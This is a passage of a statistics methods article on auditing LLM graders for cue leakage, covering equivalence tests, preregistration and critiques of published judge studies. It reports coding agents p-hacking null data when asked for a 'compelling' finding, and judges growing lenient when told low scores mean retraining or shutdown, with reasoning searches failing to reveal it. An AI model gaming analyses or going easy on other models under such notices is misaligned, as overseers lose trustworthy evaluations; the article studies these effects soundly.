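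It is less clear whether the value of the earlier score matters. On one creative writing task, which the researchers picked because the effect was strong, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full metadata. Earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 had nearly the same effect, as if any failing score made the judge stricter. But on a summarising task, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points, so the evidence for a simple on-off response is weak.

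The study's 441 marketing messages came from a company's compliance system, in which an older Llama-3-8B classifier had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again. Of the 222 that the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 labelled this many correctly:

| Prompt | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| No metadata | 48 (21.6%) |
| Revision label only | 51 (23.0%) |
| Full metadata, including the wrong earlier label | 25 (11.3%) |

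The full metadata cut corrections roughly in half, while the revision label alone had no such effect. This suggests that the earlier label caused most of the drop, although the attempt number appeared with it. Accuracy on the other 219 messages fell 7.8 points (interval −12.3 to −3.2).

Neither result shows how much accuracy the company would lose by passing the old labels on. GPT-4.1 was given only wrong labels, but in practice about half would be correct, and a correct label might prevent some errors. This makes the test a good check of whether GPT-4.1's judgment was independent but a poor estimate of the overall loss of accuracy.

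### How large an effect matters

The smallest effect that matters depends on the decision the grader informs. Suppose a tutoring service grades 10,000 answers a week and staff spend three minutes rechecking each failed one. Each percentage point of net shift towards failing adds 100 rechecks a week, or five hours of work. If staff can spare ten hours a week, they can absorb a shift of up to 2 points. A shift towards passing lets more wrong answers reach students unchecked, so the service might tolerate only half a point in that direction.

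A cue changes the order of two models on a leaderboard only if it shifts their scores by different amounts and that difference is larger than the gap between the scores. The gaps can be small. Yorke scored three identical runs against published results for 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several neighbours were within about two points of it. An author label that added two points to one of these models' scores could change its rank.

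Once a tester has chosen the smallest effect that matters, the expected flip rate determines how many items the test needs:

```
smallest detectable shift  ≈  2.8 × √( flip rate / n )
items needed               ≈  7.8 × flip rate / shift²

2.8 = 1.96 (for a 5% test) + 0.84 (for an 80% chance of detection)
```

At a flip rate of 9%, a test with 400 items can reliably detect a shift of 4.2 points, while detecting a shift of 2 points takes about 1,760 items. The worked example's estimate of −4.0 was so near the limit of what its sample could detect that it may well be too large in magnitude, as estimates near that limit tend to be. Psychologists learned this from small priming studies.

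Many tests are too small to detect the effects they are meant to measure. *JudgeSense* reports the smallest detectable effect for each combination of judge and task, and in 36 of the 87 combinations it analysed, the estimated effect was smaller than that. It rightly treats those results as uninformative rather than as evidence of no effect.

### Supporting a claim of no important leakage

A result that isn't significant can mean only that the test was too small. An equivalence test addresses this by requiring evidence that the effect is small. The tester sets the largest tolerable shift in each direction and runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test puts its full 5% in one tail.

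These invented results show what can happen with limits of ±2 points:

| Items | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Net shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 26 | 10 | −4.0 | −6.4 to −1.6 | Leakage, probably large enough to matter |
| 400 | 12 | 10 | −0.5 | −2.4 to +1.4 | Undecided |
| 1,600 | 48 | 40 | −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.5 | No important net shift |
| 10,000 | 500 | 400 | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Leakage, but too small to matter |

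The result of McNemar's test is not significant for either the 400-item test, which had 22 flips, or the 1,600-item test, but only the 1,600-item test supports the claim that there was no important shift.

Kaplan (2026) used this approach in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to test whether fine-tuning on harmful advice had changed how models behave. When a comparison showed no change, Kaplan reported the smallest range around zero that contained the 90% interval, so that readers could apply their own limits. For the undecided result in the table, that range would be ±2.4 points. Kaplan's own reference value was ±5 points, which Kaplan admits was not fixed before taking the measurements. A limit that a tester picks after seeing the interval is worth little, because the tester can always find one that the result satisfies.

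Kaplan also checked the analysis by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference was zero. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The same check works in a leakage test, by comparing the control prompt with its rerun. If more than about one interval in 20 excludes zero, the intervals are too narrow.

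Opposite changes cancel out in the net shift, so showing that there is no important leakage also requires an upper limit on the excess flip rate. If a cue could favour one group of answers, such as those from one company's models, each group needs its own test.

The claim also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained one model on data that was three-quarters harmful advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest changed by −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). That result would have passed an equivalence test with limits of ±5 points, but with reasoning off, the rate fell by 30 points.

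### Current guidance

Official guidance now covers most of the basic statistics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is the work of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to run each item several times, choose the number of items with a power analysis, report standard errors or intervals, check LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and check graders for bias. But interpreting the results is outside its scope, so it doesn't help a tester decide whether a 4-point shift is acceptable.

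Larger tests can use more detailed methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's summary, uses mixed models, which separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis from two models to any number, and the same method should work for several versions of a grading prompt. *Skewed Score* (2025) is the most relevant to leakage because it estimates a grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, together with the quality of the answers, though its examples use simulated data. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates grouped standard errors and sample sizes.

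These calculations don't help if the test leaves out an important source of variation. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals ignore the effects of prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge, and that the problem worsens with more data. This happens because more data narrows the interval without reducing those effects.

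## Fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance

Confidence intervals are calculated on the assumption that the tester would have run the same analysis whatever the results looked like, which is often false. A tester who finds no effect can try another wording of the cue or another way of counting, and each attempt is another chance to mistake noise for leakage. The usual remedy is preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, methods and analysis made before collecting the data.

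### The choices a test leaves open

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing some results. Seven of them come up in almost any test of a grader.

| Choice | How it can drift towards a finding |
|---|---|
| Model version | Switching to another version after the first shows no effect |
| Cue wording | Rephrasing the cue until the scores move |
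| Temperature | Reporting only the setting with the largest shift |
| Retries | Rerunning only the verdicts that look odd |
| Parsing | Deciding whether "7 or 8" means 7 after seeing which helps |
| Exclusions | Dropping "unclear" answers that happen to weaken the effect |
| Outcome | Reporting the pass rate because the average score didn't change |

A tester can defend almost any of these decisions individually. The trouble comes from making them with the results in view. Suppose a cue has no effect and the tester uses the usual 5% significance level:

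```
chance of at least one false finding  =  1 − 0.95^k
k = number of independent tests

3 cue wordings            k =  3     14%
× 2 temperatures          k =  6     26%
× 2 outcomes              k = 12     46%
× 2 parsing rules         k = 24     71%
```

These percentages are too high for a real test, because the 24 results are not independent. They come from the same answers, and the three wordings usually share a control run, so one unusual control run would make all three appear to show leakage.

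Running several overlapping tests still raises the chance of a false finding. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. In each one, the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten people per group, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each freedom alone produced a false finding in 8% to 13% of experiments. All four together raised the rate to 61%, about what 18 independent tests would produce. Simmons and colleagues then used the same freedoms on 20 real students and reported that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth.

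Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) argue in *Psychology’s Renaissance* that so many small studies in psychology succeeded because researchers rarely threw a failed study away. Instead, they argue, researchers reanalysed it until something was significant and published it as a success.

Researchers who label data with language models have more choices to make, such as which model and prompt to use. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, with five to seven prompts per task, and then tested whether groups of texts differed. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

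Preregistration would not have solved all of this. Even a combination picked at random gave a false difference more than a quarter of the time, presumably because models mislabel some groups' texts more than others'. A leakage test is less prone to this problem because it compares the same answers with and without the cue.

The risk may be greater when an AI agent runs the audit. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but the correction failed because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data.

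*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Two agents told to look for support for a particular hypothesis barely changed their estimates, although one changed its verdicts. Perhaps the agents in the first experiment had more room to search because they could also choose the question. In either case, a tester who delegates an audit should put the complete analysis plan in the agent's instructions, which Gunsilius and colleagues say would remove this kind of selection.

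### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form for experiments on AI systems. Its main fields are:

| Field | What the researcher records beforehand |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, access date, temperature and other sampling settings, and limits on length, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system messages and worked examples, and the method for retrieving any documents |
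| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |
| Hypothesis tests | Which analyses are tests and which are exploration, with the primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule |
| Evaluator | The prompt and version of any model that scores the outputs, and what happens if it refuses or disagrees with another |
| Exclusions | What counts as a malformed or refused response, and whether to drop it, retry it or give it a category |
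| Robustness checks | Every wording, model and setting to try, with a commitment to report them all |
| Staged designs | Rules for changing the design after a first stage, such as using harder items if accuracy exceeds 90% |
| Sharing | Whether and where the raw outputs, data and code will be available |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

Vaccaro intends the evaluator field for a second model that scores the first model's output. In a leakage test, the grader is the model under study, so its prompt and version belong in the first two fields. The evaluator field then covers any other model that extracts verdicts from the grader's text. The form should identify both models because a change to either could change the results.

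The pilot history is the most valuable addition. A tester who tried 15 wordings and registered the one with the largest effect may have done nothing wrong, but readers should expect that effect to shrink. Without the history, they can't tell whether the tester chose the wording this way or kept the first one they wrote.

The economist Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because searching for a result becomes so easy. In Vaccaro's simulation, the effect of an irrelevant number ranged from negative to strongly positive across 2,430 combinations of choices. This shows that some restraint is needed, but not that preregistration provides it, because the same low cost lets a tester run the entire experiment in secret, register it afterwards and sign the attestation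 anyway. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, and relies on the public record to make lying riskier.

### Registering before the model exists

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to close this loophole. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, then registers it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The real test runs on the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody can have tuned the prompts to it.

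To test the idea, they needed questions with known answers, so that any finding would be false:

- **Peer reviews.** Models labelled 100 reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate widely available public language models, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. A result of 3% or more counted as a false finding.
- **Food diaries.** Models compared 100 pairs of consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower about half the time. A result of 53% or more for the second day counted as a false finding.

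Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations. The configurations differed in their instructions, worked examples, sampling settings and whether the model received one item or ten at once. The researchers deliberately biased some prompts towards the false answer. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

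| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| False findings as a share of all valid results | 12% (23 of 197) | 24% (44 of 184) |

The last row helps explain the others. On the diaries, 27% of false findings carried over to the next model, but 24% of all results were false findings, so a configuration that had "worked" on one model was almost no more likely than any other to work on the next. On the reviews, 26% carried over, while only 12% of all results were false findings, so some configurations did transfer.

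However, the thresholds were very low. With 100 pairs of diary entries, a result must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 44 false findings did. An ordinary significance test would have rejected most of the rest without waiting. Thomas and colleagues chose low thresholds to detect shifts of about 3 points, so 73% is not an estimate of how many published false findings the protocol would prevent.

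They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the preceding model, GPT-5.4, six did not do so on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results, but testing seven configurations on a single new model adds little precision.

The protocol seems to add little delay. Someone registering on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. The protocol also did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create real differences, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on a repeat.

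### Auditing a grader that is already in use

Waiting for another model makes sense when testing a general claim, such as that LLM judges favour answers with an expert label, but not when auditing one deployed grader. A tutoring service needs to know whether earlier scores affect its current grader, and testing next month's model won't show this. Leakage also differs between models, so a real fault in the current grader might be absent from the next one, and the tester would then wrongly dismiss it as a false finding.

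The tester can hold out items and cue wordings instead. For prompts that classify text, Lin recommends refining the prompt on one set of texts and checking it on another. In a leakage test, the tester splits the items at random before the first run, keeping related items together, and splits the cue wordings the same way. If the pipeline always inserts the same line, only the items need splitting, because the grader will never receive other wordings.

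The best held-out items are ones that don't exist when the plan is registered. A service that grades 10,000 answers a week can register its plan on Sunday and use answers that students submit from Monday onwards. Nobody can have run the grader on those answers beforehand, so the audit gets the main benefit of the next-model protocol without changing the model.

Suppose that human reviewers at the service type a short note with the earlier score, so that its wording varies. A preregistration for this cue could be as short as this (the details are invented):

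```
EFFECT OF A LOW EARLIER SCORE ON THE PASS RATE
Registered 1 March. The test answers do not exist yet.

GRADING RULE     Give an independent score from 1 to 10 for
                 accuracy and clarity. 7 or more is a pass.

GRADER           Deployed model (exact version name), with its
                 usual prompt, settings and output format.
                 Full prompt attached.

HYPOTHESIS       A note with a low earlier score lowers the
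                 pass rate.

The pilot runs used 400 older answers and six wordings. Two of the wordings lowered the pass rate, and about 9% of verdicts differed between the cue and placebo versions.

ITEMS            2,000 random answers from 2-8 March, with no
                 more than one answer per question.

CUE              4 new wordings of "Earlier score: 4/10"
                 (attached), one per answer at random.

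PLACEBO TEXT     "Page number: 4/10", in 4 matching forms.

PRIMARY OUTCOME  Pass rate with the cue minus pass rate with
                 the placebo text. One run of each prompt.

THRESHOLD        Leakage: the whole 95% interval is below 0.
                 No important fall: the whole 90% interval is
                 above -2 points.
                 Neither of these: undecided.

If the program cannot read a score, the prompt is rerun once. If that fails, the answer is excluded from the results for both versions of the prompt. Failures are reported separately for each version, and the result is undecided if more than 1% of answers are excluded.

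Under the stopping rule, the run ends after 2,000 answers, and nobody compares the versions before then. If the model version changes during the run, the run starts again with new answers.

EXPLORATORY      Results for each wording, and for long and
                 short answers.
```

The 2-point limit is the largest fall the service's staff can absorb. Detecting a fall of that size at a flip rate of 9% takes about 1,760 answers, so 2,000 leaves a margin. The first two conclusions can both be true if there is leakage but too little to matter.

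The 1% limit on exclusions is deliberately strict, because a few per cent of missing verdicts could create or conceal the 2-point shift that the audit is meant to detect. Thomas and colleagues discarded a model's results only if more than half of its outputs were invalid, which would be too loose a limit here.

The stopping rule matters because checking the results repeatedly is another way of running many tests. In a further simulation, Simmons and colleagues started with 10 observations per group and tested for significance after each new one, up to 50. They found a false effect 22% of the time. Lin suggests that testers who don't know how many runs they will need should instead continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough, so that stopping depends on how precise the estimate is, not on whether it is significant.

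This plan has one hypothesis test. For a plan with several, Lin recommends naming a small group of primary tests and applying the Holm correction. With three cues, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. The tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If the plan has to change, Lin advises reporting both the original and revised analyses, with the reason for the change.

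### Discovery and confirmation sets

Some researchers worry that fixed plans will prevent discoveries, since many interesting findings about AI models came from unplanned exploration. This worry is reasonable for graders, because nobody can list every cue in advance, and a tester who reads odd verdicts may notice one that no published list includes.

Dividing the data into a discovery set and a confirmation set leaves room for both. On the discovery set, the tester can try any cue, wording or subset of answers, but the results are only suggestions. The tester then registers the promising ones and runs them once on the confirmation set. Suppose a tester tries 20 independent cues, none of which has any effect:

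```
discovery set only:
    1 − 0.95^20                     =  64% chance of a false finding

discovery, then confirmation in the same direction:
    1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.025)^20       =  2.5%
```

Testing in two stages misses some real effects. If each stage has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 64% pass both. A looser threshold in the discovery stage helps, because the confirmation stage will remove most of the false positives. If the tester carries forward every cue with a p-value below 0.20, about 75% of those real effects pass both stages, and the chance of a false finding among 20 useless cues is still under 10%, even before a Holm correction.

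The tester should estimate the effect's size from the confirmation set alone, because they picked the cue partly for its large effect in the discovery set.

A confirmation set can also be used only once. If the tester sees the results, rewords the cue and runs the same answers again, those answers have become discovery data. An unexpected pattern in the results, such as an effect only on long answers, is still worth reporting as exploratory. The service can then register the pattern as a hypothesis and test it on the following week's answers.

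## Checking that a result survives other reasonable choices

Preregistration stops a tester from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but the registered plan may still be an unusual one. Another team could reasonably have worded the cue differently, put it elsewhere in the prompt or handled unclear scores in another way. A many-specification analysis runs all of these versions and reports every result. (A specification is one complete set of choices about prompt, model, settings, answer parsing and analysis.)

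### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

The simulation that Vaccaro ran to argue for preregistration was an analysis of this kind. It tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it, and crossed six choices:

```
9 models  ×  3 system prompts  ×  3 anchor distances
  ×  3 ways of presenting the number  ×  5 questions
  ×  2 rules for outliers   =   2,430 specifications
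```

Each specification produced an anchoring index. Zero means no effect, and a positive index means the estimates moved towards the number. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from well below zero to above 1.

With a range that wide, a researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and truthfully report that the effect held across all three. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness, because a different choice of models would have supported the opposite conclusion.

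The range doesn't mean that the answer is arbitrary, because both results can be correct if one model anchors and another doesn't. The two outlier rules also reuse the same estimates, so the 2,430 results come from only 1,215 sets of data. Vaccaro does not report how much the index varies between identical runs, and the highest and lowest of so many noisy results would be far apart even if every true effect were the same. Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor.

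### Running and reading a grid

The wording of a cue and the rule for reading scores are different ways of measuring one effect, so it makes sense to summarise results across them. Changing the grader model or the type of answer changes which effect is being measured, so each model and answer type needs separate results.

The tester fixes the grid before running it. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of specifications together with a rule for summarising them, such as a pooled estimate or the worst case. Each specification needs its own rerun rate. A specification curve is a common way to present the results. It sorts them from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one.

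Suppose the tutoring service tries four wordings of a low earlier score in two positions. These invented figures are shifts in the pass rate, in percentage points:

| Wording | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Previously failed (4/10) | −4.6 | −5.2 |
| Earlier score: 4/10 | −3.9 | −4.4 |
| A reviewer gave this 4 out of 10 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| prior_score=4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

All eight shifts are negative, with a median of about −3.9. But if the service's own pipeline writes "prior_score=4", its grader has little or no problem, and quoting the median would mislead the staff.

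Eight negative results out of eight are also weaker evidence than eight coin tosses landing the same way, because the specifications use the same answers and the same control run. The permutation test that Lukassen and colleagues used on single cues can be extended to a whole grid. Each answer has nine verdicts, one from the control prompt and eight from prompts with a cue. If the cue has no effect, any of the nine could equally well be the control. For each answer, a program picks one verdict at random to serve as the control. It then recalculates all eight shifts and their median, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled medians are at least as far from zero as the real median, the grid as a whole shows an effect.

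The choice of measure belongs in the grid too, because it can reverse a conclusion. Lukassen and colleagues compared typed decision models with the LLM judges of 2026 on eleven tests. When they counted every changed verdict, the typical typed model looked more robust than the typical LLM judge on eight tests. When they subtracted the changes that a plain rerun would have caused, it looked more robust on only three. Their main finding, that an emotional tone biased all eight typed models, held up much better. It was the same in each of three request formats, and with the threshold for calling something a bias set at 2, 5 or 10 wrong reactions per 100 prompts.

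Yorke tested a grid of judge designs that crossed two sets of criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions. Asking for the verdict alone lowered the overall score by 3.72 points on average, while the other two choices moved it by less than half a point each. Individual verdicts were much less stable than the overall score. Only 131 of 496 prompts (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs, although some of those changes were ordinary randomness.

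In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 120 judges, one for each combination of ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. They compared the judges with people who had rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. The judges' average ratings were typically within 0.11 points of the human average on a seven-point scale, but changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points.

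In a second task, 60 judge designs marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect and were right 96.5% of the time. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passed a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. But a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors on 600 answers, so 28.9 points is about six answers. The accuracy figure is also somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the 600 answers the reference label was the verdict that at least 90% of the same designs had given.

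The choice of model mattered most in both tasks, which is a good reason not to average a leakage result over models.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

Readers can sometimes check published results in the same way without running new experiments. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become lenient when told that their verdicts will affect the graded model. The appendix lists the results for nearly every combination of judge, dataset, response type and prompt, so readers can recount them.

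The study used 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one general benchmark, MT-Bench. The responses were split equally among good answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, refusals and plainly harmful answers. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, which made 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt only described the judge as a helpful assistant. The other three each added a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

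Gupta and colleagues report that these notices lowered the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the judge and the notice. The largest fall they highlight was 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when R1 judged subtly harmful HarmBench responses under the deployment notice. They had expected that notice to make judges stricter.

Their main statistical evidence is a sign test on 72 shifts from the two safety benchmarks. They report that 58 were zero or negative, which would be very unlikely if each shift had an even chance of going either way. The appendix tables give 56:

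| Dataset | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| **Both (the 72 in the test)** | **46** | **10** | **16** |
| MT-Bench (not in the test) | 13 | 3 | 14 |

The discrepancy of two matters less than the ten ties, which the test counted as leniency. In six of them, Qwen had labelled no refusals unsafe under the baseline prompt, so its rate could not have fallen. A sign test normally leaves ties out. Without them, 46 shifts were towards leniency and 16 were away from it, which is still lopsided, but nearly all of the imbalance comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the split was 16 to 13 towards leniency, and a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance 36% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 alone supplied 10 of those 16 lenient shifts.

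The 72 shifts are not independent either, because the three notices share one baseline measurement for each judge and type of response. Averaging over the notices leaves 12 results per dataset. On HarmBench, 11 are lenient and one is zero. On WildGuard, six are lenient, five are strict and one is zero.

The published averages don't match the appendix. They are supposed to cover both safety benchmarks, but Qwen's are the averages for HarmBench alone. Each cell here gives the published figure followed by the recalculated one:

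| Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5 / −1.3 | −3.0 / −1.2 | −2.7 / −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | −3.1 / −2.6 | −2.2 / −1.7 | −2.8 / −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3 / −2.6 | −2.6 / −1.1 | −3.5 / −2.4 |

All nine recalculated averages are still negative, but the overall average is −1.6 points, a little over half the published size. The average is −2.7 on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard. The headline fall of 9.8 points did not recur on WildGuard, where the same judge became 2.4 points stricter when given the same notice and type of response.

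On MT-Bench, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient towards flawed answers under every notice, by 7.6 points on average, which supports Gupta and colleagues. But both judges also became stricter towards refusals under every notice, by 5.9 points on average, so the leniency was not general. The appendix reports McNemar's test for what it calls the five largest shifts, all of them towards leniency. However, DeepSeek-V3's shift of +11.3 points on MT-Bench refusals, which is towards strictness, is larger than four of them.

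So the notices may well have made these judges more lenient on HarmBench, especially towards subtly harmful responses, where the average shift was −5.9 points. It is less clear that the judges were reacting to the consequences. Gupta and colleagues argue that only the notice can explain a shift, because the responses never changed. But they report no reruns of the baseline, and R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed anyway. They also batched the requests by judge and prompt instead of shuffling them.

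There was also no placebo text. Each notice began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the task as an evaluation, while the baseline prompt had nothing similar. If any such notice makes a judge slightly more lenient, that would explain why the deployment notice had the opposite of the predicted effect. In a similar case, Lukassen and colleagues found that notes giving an assistant's identity, such as "Black" or "refugee", changed about 3 in 100 of the typical typed model's verdicts beyond chance. The note "software engineer" changed about 4 in 100, so the changes from the other notes aren't by themselves evidence of prejudice.

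### A search that found nothing

Gupta and colleagues also claim that the judge's reasoning shows no sign of the leniency. They searched R1's written reasoning for words and phrases connected with the notices and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this kind of bias.

The paper doesn't describe a positive control for the search. A simple one would be to plant sentences like "a low score would get this model retrained" in 50 pieces of reasoning and check that the search flags them. A harder one would use paraphrases, since a judge could discuss what happens to the model without using any of the listed words.

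Finding zero matches is also suspicious. The list includes "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "I need to be careful". A model that reasons about thousands of responses, many of them on dangerous subjects, ought to use one of those expressions occasionally, whatever notice it has received, so a working search should have raised some false alarms. Perhaps the program never passed the reasoning text to the search. The number of judgments is also uncertain, because the appendix tables account for only 3,460 of the 4,560, and most of the missing ones are from MT-Bench.

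### When the scoring method is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings, and scored most of the answers in two ways. The first was each benchmark's traditional method, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or counting words shared with the reference answer. Counting shared words gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference is "50 years". The second was an LLM judge that decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

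On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models was also more consistent across wordings with the judge, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On a mathematics benchmark whose traditional scoring recognises equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results, as expected.

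This is a strong case against many older claims about average accuracy. Individual answers were less stable than the average. Human annotators graded the answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 wordings, and for 27% of the questions at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. Yorke's verdicts also had a steady average but many individual changes.

The argument also applies only partly to graders. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts of the models that answered the questions, not the judge's prompt, so they did not test how sensitive the judge was to wording. The judge also always had the correct answer to compare with.

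A leakage test can still have the problem they describe. If a cue makes a grader write "four out of ten" instead of "4/10", a rigid parser may record a changed verdict when only the wording changed. Including two parsing rules in the grid would expose this. Parsing errors can't explain every result, however. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, emotional tone changed the verdicts of both typed decision models and LLM judges. The decision models returned probabilities, so there was no text to misread, and the LLM judges gave a readable verdict at least 98% of the time.

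### Instructions that made little difference

There is also evidence that directly nudging a model towards a conclusion can have little effect. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data from 180 published studies, five times each. One version of the instructions encouraged it to expect the published claim to hold, another told it to be sceptical, and a third was neutral.

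| Instruction | Recovered the original effect size | Reached the original conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Expect the claim to hold | 24% | 82% |
| Neutral | 24% | 80% |
| Be sceptical | 28% | 77% |

The conclusions moved slightly in the expected direction, but Holtdirk and colleagues found no clear evidence of an effect. With about 170 usable studies, they could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. They also took a majority vote over the five runs, which hides changes in single runs.

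*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Giving AI analysts different personas was enough to make them reach different and often opposing conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the personas reproduced 72% of the gap in estimates associated with the human teams' ideology. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that analysts with different models and personas reached different but defensible conclusions.

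The two sets of results may be compatible. Holtdirk and colleagues' model had the original paper and one specific claim to test, which left it less room to choose an analysis. Similarly, a grader with a precise rule and a reference answer has less freedom than one that rates "overall quality". But none of these models was grading, so the comparison is only a reason to test both kinds of rule.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* also proposes judging a single published result by its "m-value", the share of plausible analyses that would support a claim at least as strong. AI agents estimate it by trying many such analyses. An m-value of 0.02 would mean that only one plausible analysis in 50 supports a claim that strong. For a leakage test, agents could vary the cue, the placebo text and the parser in the same way.

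### Do results carry over to newer models?

Gupta and colleagues used judges from 2024 and early 2025, so their result may not apply to the judges of late 2026 even if it is correct. Lukassen and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such results hold for newer judges. In October 2026 they gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and to five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

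The effect of answer order has nearly disappeared in the newer judges, as described earlier, but the effects of emotional tone and invented citations have not weakened. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges marked down good answers that contained it. A developer who relied on a 2024 warning that judges prefer long-winded answers would now correct for the wrong bias.

Results can also differ between related models. A sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. The same sentence changed 26 and 27 in 100 verdicts, on the same measure, for two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B.

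A finding may therefore fail to replicate on a new model because the original result was an accident, like many in social priming, or because the models have changed. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by repeating the test on the original model while it is still available.

### A standard for replication

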